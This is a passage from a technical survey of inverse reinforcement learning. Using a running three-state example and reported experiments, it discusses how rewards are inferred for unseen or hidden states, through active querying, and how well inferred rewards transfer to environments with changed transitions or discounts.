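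With a uniform reference, η = ln 2 and action probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½ in states 1 and 3, the rewards in those states are −0.42, −0.42 and 0.58. All three rewards in state 2 are zero. An agent that gives up some reward to stay close to the reference, as Watson and colleagues' derivation assumes, chooses uniformly in state 2. An agent that only maximises reward leaves state 2 at once, because it can collect 0.58 per step elsewhere.

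A uniform reference has much the same effect as smoothing, but the user has to state it explicitly and can replace it with a better one. For a robot near people, a sensible reference might be to stop.

In *Learning from Demonstration Using MDP Induced Metrics*, Melo and Lopes (2010) take the default from the demonstrations themselves. They use the structure of the environment to measure how similar states are, and treat the choice of action as a classification problem. An agent in an unseen state does what the expert did in similar ones. In the three-state example, each action leads to the same place from everywhere, so a similarity measure based only on where actions lead would treat the three states as identical. The agent would correctly move from state 2 to state 3. Melo and Lopes report that this generalises about as well as IRL, with much less computation while the agent is running.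 The method works only if the expert wants the same thing in states that look alike, and it does not recover a reward.

### A margin against untried actions

Another default is to assume that actions nobody took are bad. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use this assumption as one of several ways to narrow a feasible set. (This is a different Kim from the one who studied deadlines.) Their observer watches several imperfect demonstrators and knows an upper limit on how much return each one loses. Each limit gives a linear constraint on the reward, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy all of them. Poiani and colleagues' approach is similar but also needs an optimal demonstrator.

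The set still contains constant rewards, under which all behaviour is equally good. To exclude these, Kim and colleagues can require every action that no demonstrator took to fall short by at least a margin δ. More exactly, there must be a number v(s) for each state such that

v(s) − r(s,a) − γ E[v(s')] ≥ δ

for every untried action, and the left-hand side must be at least zero for the others. The numbers v(s) need not be the true values of the states, only upper limits on them.

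No one has tried any action in state 2 of the example, so all three actions must have values below v(2). This pushes v(2) up without ranking the actions. The margin makes going to state 2 less attractive, but it doesn't help an agent already there choose among them.

A wide margin can even exclude the true reward. Moving from state 2 to state 3 is worth 2, so v(2) must be at least 2 + δ. Under that condition, moving from state 1 to state 2 is worth at least 1 + ½δ, which must be at least δ less than the value of state 1, which is 2. Both conditions can hold only if δ is ⅔ or less. A margin of 1 would match the actual loss from every mistake in the example, but it would also treat the best action in state 2 as a mistake.

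By their Theorem K.3, a policy loses at least δ for each untried action it uses, with later steps discounted, minus an allowance for the demonstrators' own imperfection. Suppose the demonstrator is optimal. A detour from state 1 through state 2 to state 3 uses untried actions on its first two steps, which have discount weights 1 and ½, so it must lose at least 1½δ. When the margin δ is as large as permitted, this lower bound is 1, which is exactly what the detour loses under the true reward.

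### Choosing a reward by contrast

Even with a margin, many rewards remain possible. Kim and colleagues choose the one that maximizes the difference between the demonstrators' average return and that of a clearly worse baseline policy. They require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1.

Suppose the demonstrator in the example starts in state 1, moves to state 3 and stays there, while the baseline acts uniformly at random. The demonstrator's largest excess over the baseline is in how often it stays in state 3, so the method puts the whole reward on that action. This is a good choice because an agent with this reward moves from state 2 to state 3.

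Suppose only the baseline changes, and it now stays in state 1 forever. With the same demonstrations, the method can split the reward between moving from state 1 to state 3 and staying in state 3. Every split with up to three-quarters of the reward on the move gives the same contrast. If more than half is on the move, the best action in state 2 is to go to state 1 to collect that reward.

A further demonstrator can replace part of the default with evidence. Kim and colleagues prove that one is certain to narrow the feasible set if the limit on its loss is smaller than

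(discounted share of time it spends on actions new to the data) / (number of state-action pairs already in the data)

A demonstrator who makes the detour through state 2 spends ¾ of its discounted time on new actions. The earlier data contain two state-action pairs, so the threshold is ⅜. On the same scale, the detour loses only ⅙. An observer who knows this limit learns that state 2 can't be a disaster, which the margin alone would not have shown.

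Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals. In one experiment, each demonstrator knew how to use a single portal and ignored the others, so none was close to optimal. They compared their method with maximum entropy IRL, and measured how far the true optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the learned reward:

| Demonstrators | Number | Shortfall, feasible set | Shortfall, maximum entropy |
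|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Each knows one different portal | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy IRL barely improves in the last two rows because it gives high rewards to frequent behaviour, and most demonstrators walk past most portals. The feasible-set method can combine what each demonstrator does well. A constant reward would get a perfect score of zero on this measure, so low scores are meaningful here only because the contrast with the baseline excludes constant rewards.

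A second experiment avoids this weakness. Five demonstrators wrote sequences of calls to five arithmetic tools, and each knew how to use only one. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to estimate the advantage directly, without choosing any V. They then checked how often it ranked a correct response above one with at most one error. Their method averaged 70% and maximum entropy IRL 32%, while a constant reward would get 50%. Their method reached 64% with one demonstrator and 75% with all five.

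These results assume that someone can state how much each demonstrator loses. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these losses are often unknown and suggest tuning the limits on them, starting loose and tightening while performance holds up, which makes the limits another of the algorithm's defaults.

### Behaviour out of sight

An agent may also act in a state while nobody is watching. This differs from never visiting the state, because an observer can sometimes infer what the agent did from what happened before and after the gap.

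Suppose a camera covers states 1 and 3 of the example but not state 2. If the agent disappears after leaving state 1, it must be in state 2. If it reappears in state 3 one step later, it moved there from state 2, and each extra step out of sight means it stayed in state 2. So the observer can work out everything the agent does in state 2 without seeing it there.

An algorithm that drops the hidden steps loses this information. Bogert and Doshi (2014), in *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions*, do this in a patrolling problem. Two robots go back and forth along corridors. A third watches from a side room, learns their rewards, predicts their movements, and tries to reach a goal without being seen. The third robot sees only part of the corridors, so the method compares predicted and observed features only in the visible states. It also models what the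 patrollers do when they meet in a narrow corridor, where one of them has to give way.

In the physical trials, the watching robot could see about 10% of the area. Its success rate rose to about 60% as it watched for longer, and did not differ significantly from the rate in simulation. In simulation, with long observation times such as 350 seconds, the method did as well as a robot that already knew the patrollers' policies. Hidden steps had little effect on performance here, at least with that much observation, because the rewards had a simple structure and the patrollers repeated the same route, so the robot could learn enough from glimpses of it.

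Observing a larger area did not always help. A version of the method that ignored the meetings between patrollers became less accurate as the visible area grew, and it did no better with the full area visible than with 10% of it. The additional meetings in view did not fit its model, so it probably treated them as noise.

Dropping hidden steps causes more trouble when a feature occurs mainly out of sight. *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion* (Bogert and Doshi, 2017) gives the example of a patroller that always turns round where the observer can't see it. Dropping the hidden steps then leaves no data to determine the reward for turning round.

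The alternative is to average over what might have happened. In 2016, Bogert, Lin and colleagues, in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, proposed a method that alternates between two steps:

- It uses the current reward to work out how probable each way of filling the gaps is, given the visible steps.
- It averages the features over all these possibilities and fits a new reward to the result.

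The method repeats both steps until the reward stops changing. It can settle on a poor solution, so it starts from several random rewards and keeps the result with the highest entropy.

The first test simulated a drone following a fugitive across a 3 × 4 grid, where forest hides some cells. A method that ignored the hidden steps still made large errors after 50 recordings. The 2014 method and the averaging method both eventually reached zero error. When the hidden cells changed from one recording to the next, only the averaging method could be applied.

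In the second test, a robot arm learned from a person who sorted 24 balls into two bins by colour. Half of the balls were soft clay and needed a gentle grip, but the recording didn't show how hard the person gripped:

| Method | Correctly sorted | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden data | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| 2014 method | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| Averages over hidden data | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Sees the grip | 23 | 1 | 0 |

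A gentle grip usually takes longer, so the averaging method could infer the grip from the recorded durations, much as the observer in the camera example uses the time the agent spends out of sight. Its learned weights differed considerably from those of the method that was given the grip data, but both methods handled each kind of ball the same way. The evidence is thin, with one demonstration and one set of 24 balls per method.

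Averaging can't recover information that the recording doesn't contain. If the camera covers only state 1, an agent that leaves and never returns could be in state 2 or state 3. A reward of 1 for moving to state 2 explains the recording exactly as well as a reward of 1 for moving to state 3. The method fills the gap with the behaviour that its current reward predicts, so if the starting guess favours state 2, the final estimate will tend to favour it too.

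The number of ways to fill a gap also grows exponentially with its length, and faster with two patrollers. Bogert and Doshi (2017) therefore sample possible histories instead of listing them all. Their method fills the gaps at random, then repeatedly redraws small blocks of steps so that they fit their neighbours. They report more accurate learning on the patrol problem when time is limited. In *I2RL*, Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2021) update the reward as new recordings arrive. They prove a probabilistic limit on the error that holds even when part of the behaviour is hidden, and report significantly better performance on patrols than methods that process all the recordings at once.

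### Asking instead of assuming

If the expert is available, the observer can ask it what it would do in an unseen state. This approach is called active IRL, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists it alongside learning from incomplete observations.

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the Bayesian method to choose the questions. They draw many rewards from the updated distribution, compute the policy for each, and ask about the state where these policies disagree most.

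They measure uncertainty about the probability of an action, which separates the observer's ignorance from the agent's indifference. Suppose that the three single-action policies for state 2 are equally likely. A third of the sampled policies then move to state 3 with probability 1, and the rest with probability 0, so the observer should ask. If every sampled policy instead gives this move a probability of exactly ⅓, the observer knows that the agent is indifferent, so there is nothing to ask. Averaging the policies first would hide the difference, since both cases average to ⅓.

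The purpose is to use fewer demonstrations than other methods while estimating the reward about as accurately, and Lopes and colleagues illustrate this in simulated problems. How many demonstrations a question saves depends on the prior. If the rewards in different states are unrelated, each answer is mostly about one state, so the observer has to work through the unseen states one by one. If a few weights determine all the rewards, a good question can settle several states at once, as a single demonstration from state 1 did in the earlier example with a cost of travelling.

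In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) study an observer that doesn't know where actions lead and must reach a state to find out what the expert would do there. Their algorithm, AceIRL, keeps a range of plausible rewards and plans its exploration to reach the states that should narrow this range most. They prove that in the worst case it needs about as many samples as a method that can query any state directly. In simulations, it clearly outperformed simpler ways of exploring.

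An optimal agent's answers about its actions still don't show how much reward each mistake would lose, so learning this requires questions about amounts. Kim and colleagues show how to use statements that one demonstrator does better than another by at least a certain amount.

Suppose three agents start in state 3. Ann stays there, Ben goes to state 1 and comes straight back, and Cleo goes to state 1 and stays there. If someone tells the observer that Ann does better than Ben by at least 1, then moving from state 3 to state 1 must lose at least 1, because that is Ben's only mistake. If Ben also does better than Cleo by at least 1, then staying in state 1 must lose at least 1 too. Kim and colleagues prove that such margins add up along a chain of comparisons, so the best and worst policies here must differ by at least 2, which excludes every constant reward. The observer learns this without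 knowing η or assuming anything about how often the agents make mistakes.

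## Reusing the reward in a changed environment

Whether an inferred reward stays useful after the environment changes depends on what changes and on which numbers the observer had to guess. The choice of the state values V is harmless in the original environment and when only the starting state changes, but it matters if actions lead to different states or the agent's discount factor changes.

### A new starting state or a blocked route

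An observer who has seen an optimal agent only in states 1 and 3 has to guess the row of A for state 2. A new agent that starts in state 2 acts on that guess. If the guess is (0, −1, −1), the agent goes to state 1 first and loses 1 under the true reward. If the guess is (−1, 0, −1), it stays in state 2 forever and loses 2, which is all it could have obtained. The choice of V does not affect either outcome.

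V is also harmless if an obstacle removes action 3 from state 1, because the remaining actions still lead to the same states. But the agent now needs its second-best action, which the optimal policy does not reveal. If both mistakes lose 1, the best plan is a detour through state 2, worth 1. If A(1,2) is −1000 instead, the detour is worth −998, and the agent should stay in state 1 for a reward of 0. An observer who has inferred the advantages from a noisy policy can choose correctly between the two.

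### When actions lead somewhere new

Even an observer who knows every advantage still has to choose V. With A = (−1, −1, 0) in every state, two of the possible rewards are:

| Reward | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: V = (0, 0, 0) | −1, −1, 0 | −1, −1, 0 | −1, −1, 0 |
| Shaped: V = (0, 10, 0) | −1, −6, 0 | 9, 4, 10 | −1, −6, 0 |

Both make "always move to state 3" optimal, and a noisy agent would also behave identically under the two. Now let action 1 in state 1 lead to state 2, with everything else as before. Under the flat reward, action 3 is still best. Under the shaped reward, the agent does better to take action 1 for −1, collect 9 by returning from state 2 to state 1, and repeat:

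V(1) = −1 + ½(9 + ½V(1)), so V(1) = 14/3

Action 3 in state 1 is worth only ⅔. The agent would even leave state 3 to join this loop, so its best policy is to take action 1 everywhere. Under the flat reward, that policy gets −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

The shaped reward makes state 2 worth 10 more, and it cancels this with a deduction of 5 from every action that leads there. Action 1 in state 1 did not lead there, so it has no such deduction. In general, if only the effects of unplayed actions change, taking action a once and then following the old policy is worth

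V(s) + A(s,a) + γ(E_new[V(s')] − E_old[V(s')])

The old policy stops being optimal when the last term outweighs the loss A(s,a) for at least one action. Here, that happens for any compatible reward with V(2) more than 2 above V(1).

Setting V to zero everywhere makes the reward equal to A, which penalises every departure from the old policy. That policy then stays optimal even if the actions lead to different states, so the reward is no more useful than a copy of the policy. Suppose actions 1 and 3 swap their effects in every state. An agent with the flat reward keeps taking action 3 and ends up in state 1. An agent that gets 2 for every move from state 3 takes action 1 and reaches state 3. Both rewards explain the original behaviour, so that behaviour doesn't reveal whether the observed agent cared about the action or the state it led to.

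The reward could also depend on the state the agent actually reaches. The deduction of 5 would then apply whenever action 1 led to state 2, and shaping would do no harm. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of shaping preserves preferences under any transition probabilities (Proposition 86). But the observer has never seen action 1 lead from state 1 to state 2, and so has no basis in the data for choosing this form over another.

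### A more patient agent

Changing the discount has a similar effect, even if every action leads where it did before. Under the shaped reward, going from state 1 to state 2 and then to state 3 gives −6 and then 10. At a discount of ½ this is worth −1, so the agent goes straight to state 3. The detour becomes worthwhile once the discount exceeds 0.6. At 0.7, the best plan is to go to state 2 and stay there, collecting 4 at every step. Under the flat reward, the best plan is still to go straight to state 3 at any discount.

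With a larger potential, a smaller change in the discount can change the best policy. If V(2) is 1000 instead of 10, a discount of just over 0.501 is enough.

### How far apart compatible rewards can be

To measure such errors, Skalse and Abate use a distance between rewards called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). They first replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and redistribution among next states. They then scale both to length 1 and take half the straight-line distance between them. The result ranges from 0, when the two rewards rank all policies in the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. A small distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss from using one reward in place of the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

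Four of their theorems apply this to an observer who knows the agent's policy exactly:

- If the transition probabilities change at all, even in a single state, the policy no longer guarantees a reward with the right optimal policies (Theorem 52). The compatible rewards then include pairs as far apart as the distance allows (Theorem 53).
- The same two conclusions hold if the discount changes at all, unless the agent's actions have no influence on where it goes (Theorems 54 and 55).

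These results cover optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising agents. Skalse and Abate illustrate the theorems on transitions with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to land one cell to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward that fits their description gives 1 for each of these landings. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1, so if moves to the left have the opposite rewards, the two are equivalent on the slippery grid. When the grid stops being slippery, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

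This is a worst case over all compatible rewards, including those that depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate note that Theorems 52 and 53 no longer apply if the reward depends only on the state and action. But the problem in the three-state example remains under that restriction. After action 1 changes, setting V(2) to X or −X has the same effect as adding or subtracting ½X from the flat reward for that action. As X grows, this term dominates, and the distance between the two rewards approaches 1.

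The theorems also matter when the agent stays in its original environment, because an observer who is wrong about that environment's transitions or discount may infer a reward with the wrong optimal policies there (Theorems 62 and 63).

### Several environments

If a second environment can expose a bad choice of V, observing the agent there should help rule it out. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish representational ambiguity, which they regard as superficial, from experimental ambiguity, which observing more environments can remove. If the observer can design the environments freely, on the order of log(d/ε) environments are enough, where d is the size of the problem and ε is the permitted error.

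A simple choice shows why so few environments can be enough, even with an optimal agent. Suppose state 1 gives a reward of 0, state 3 gives 1, and state 2 gives an unknown x between them. The agent can either stay in state 2 permanently or take a lottery that puts it permanently in state 3 with probability p and in state 1 otherwise. It takes the lottery if p is greater than x. If each new environment sets p to the midpoint of the remaining range for x, each choice halves that range, so ten environments determine x to within about 0.001. The observer thus learns the size of a reward from an optimal agent, which is impossible in one fixed environment.

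In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh also consider tasks that the observer does not choose. They bound the number of mistakes the observer makes while learning, even if an adversary picks the tasks.

Noisy agents reveal more in each environment, so two can be enough. Cao and colleagues consider two entropy-maximising agents with the same reward but different transitions or discounts. The observer must know both policies in full. The reward is then unique up to a constant if no non-constant potentials φ₁ and φ₂ produce the same change in the reward:

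φ₁(s) − γ₁E₁[φ₁(s')] = φ₂(s) − γ₂E₂[φ₂(s')] for all s and a

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this into a computable test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action, they write the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ contain that action's transition probabilities in the two environments. They then stack the results for all actions. The reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states.

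Suppose that the observer sees a noisy agent in the original three-state example, and again after action 1 in state 1 is changed to lead to state 2. If the agent's action probabilities remain ¼, ¼ and ½ everywhere, the shaped reward is ruled out, but the rank is 4, one less than required. The comparison shows that shaping must add the same amount to the values of states 1 and 2, but not how much it adds to the value of state 3 relative to them. Observing the agent in a further environment where some action leads to state 3 instead of state 2 would determine this.

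The observer does not need to identify the reward fully to predict behaviour in a particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward transfers if and only if observing the agent in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further (Theorem 11). In the example, the observer can already predict how the agent will behave if action 2 in state 3 starts to lead to state 1, because only the difference between states 1 and 2 matters.

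Some ambiguity about the reward remains no matter how many environments we observe. If the weather affects a farmer but no action affects the weather, the farmer will behave the same way whether they like sunshine a great deal or not at all. This ambiguity matters only if the farmer learns to control the weather. Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward in a 400-state grid with random wind, but observing agents under four wind distributions was still enough to predict behaviour under any other distribution.

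### Agents with different discounts

The policies of two agents in the same environment can also determine the reward up to a constant if one agent is more patient than the other. Rolland and colleagues show that this holds under the same condition that lets one noisy policy determine a state-only reward. The three-state example meets this condition. A noisy agent with a discount factor of 0.7 would favor state 2 under the shaped reward but not under the flat one.

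This theorem requires both full policies, but the comparison can also help when a state is hidden. Suppose that two agents with discounts of ½ and 0.7 both play ¼, ¼ and ½ in states 1 and 3, with η = ln 2 and noise around the optimal Q-function, and nobody has seen either of them in state 2. Choose the constant in the reward so that V(1) = 0 for the less patient agent. The equations for moves between states 1 and 3 then make both states worth 0 to both agents. Moves to state 2 give

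½V(2) = 0.7V'(2)

where V' is the value for the more patient agent. If V(2) were not zero, V'(2) would therefore have to be closer to zero. But the reward for leaving state 2 is worth the same to both agents, and staying there forever is worth more to the patient agent if the reward is positive and less if it is negative. State 2 must therefore be worth 0 to both. The observer now knows all six rewards in states 1 and 3, up to the constant, and the largest reward in state 2. Only the choice of action in state 2 remains open, and this matters if a new agent starts there.

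The observer has to know the two discounts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) calls this requirement unrealistic and develops algorithms that recover the discounts along with a shared reward.

### From full policies to demonstrations

The rank test is pass or fail, but estimated policies always contain errors, so a pass can be misleading. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give an example in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. There are two states, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for being in one of them. Its actions have no effect in the first environment, and in the second only one action in one state has a tiny effect. The pair of environments passes the rank test, yet a reward with the opposite sign explains the agent's behaviour in both almost perfectly. In a third environment where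 actions matter, this reward leads to very poor behaviour.

They therefore measure how different the environments are with principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines. Each environment has its own set of shaping changes. Constant changes belong to both sets, so the smallest angle between the sets is always zero. The second angle, θ₂, shows how nearly they share another direction. If each agent falls short by at most ε̂ under the inferred reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

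ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

Here η measures how strongly the agent's preference for randomness curves the problem, and σ is another constant of the problem. This η is not the noise parameter used elsewhere. Halving a small angle therefore makes the bound about four times as large. The constants can be very large. With four actions and a discount of 0.9, one factor for entropy-maximising agents is 4¹², or about 17 million. The bound gives only a sufficient condition, so transfer may be much better than it guarantees. In the paper's grid experiments, with winds from different directions, transfer improved as the angle grew.

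Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from one agent transfers approximately to similar environments. This is consistent with Theorem 53 because they limit the size of the reward and do not let it depend on the next state. These restrictions rule out the huge potentials that cause the worst case, so a small change in the environment can do only limited damage.

Their results use finite demonstrations instead of full policies, but assume that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), considers one source environment and one target. Estimating the reward first and then planning with it carries errors from the source into the target, so the paper's method solves the equations for both environments together. This removes the leading effect of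 those errors, and results from a sepsis simulator supported the comparison. The source data must still cover what the agent will do in the target.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop the coverage assumptions. They study entropy-maximising agents whose rewards are weighted sums of known features. The observer first sees the agent in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the environment it expects to learn most from. By their Theorem 3.7, the loss in a new environment has two parts. One is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The other does not shrink with more demonstrations, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal, such as rewards in states the agent can never reach.

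Villin and colleagues tested this on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method saw 100 demonstrations, and the table gives its worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. The ten training environments were either all about equally different from one another or a mixture of similar and very different ones:

| Method | Equally different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing environments from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
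| Seeing each in turn, then choosing | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Seeing each in turn throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

IRL in a single environment did worse than copying the policy, so the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies fails here. The best method skips the initial round that the theoretical guarantee requires, which suggests that this requirement is stricter than necessary.

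In another test, the observer chose from 100 mazes and often picked ones where the agent could not reach any goal. An agent in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the ordinary squares it can reach have the same reward.
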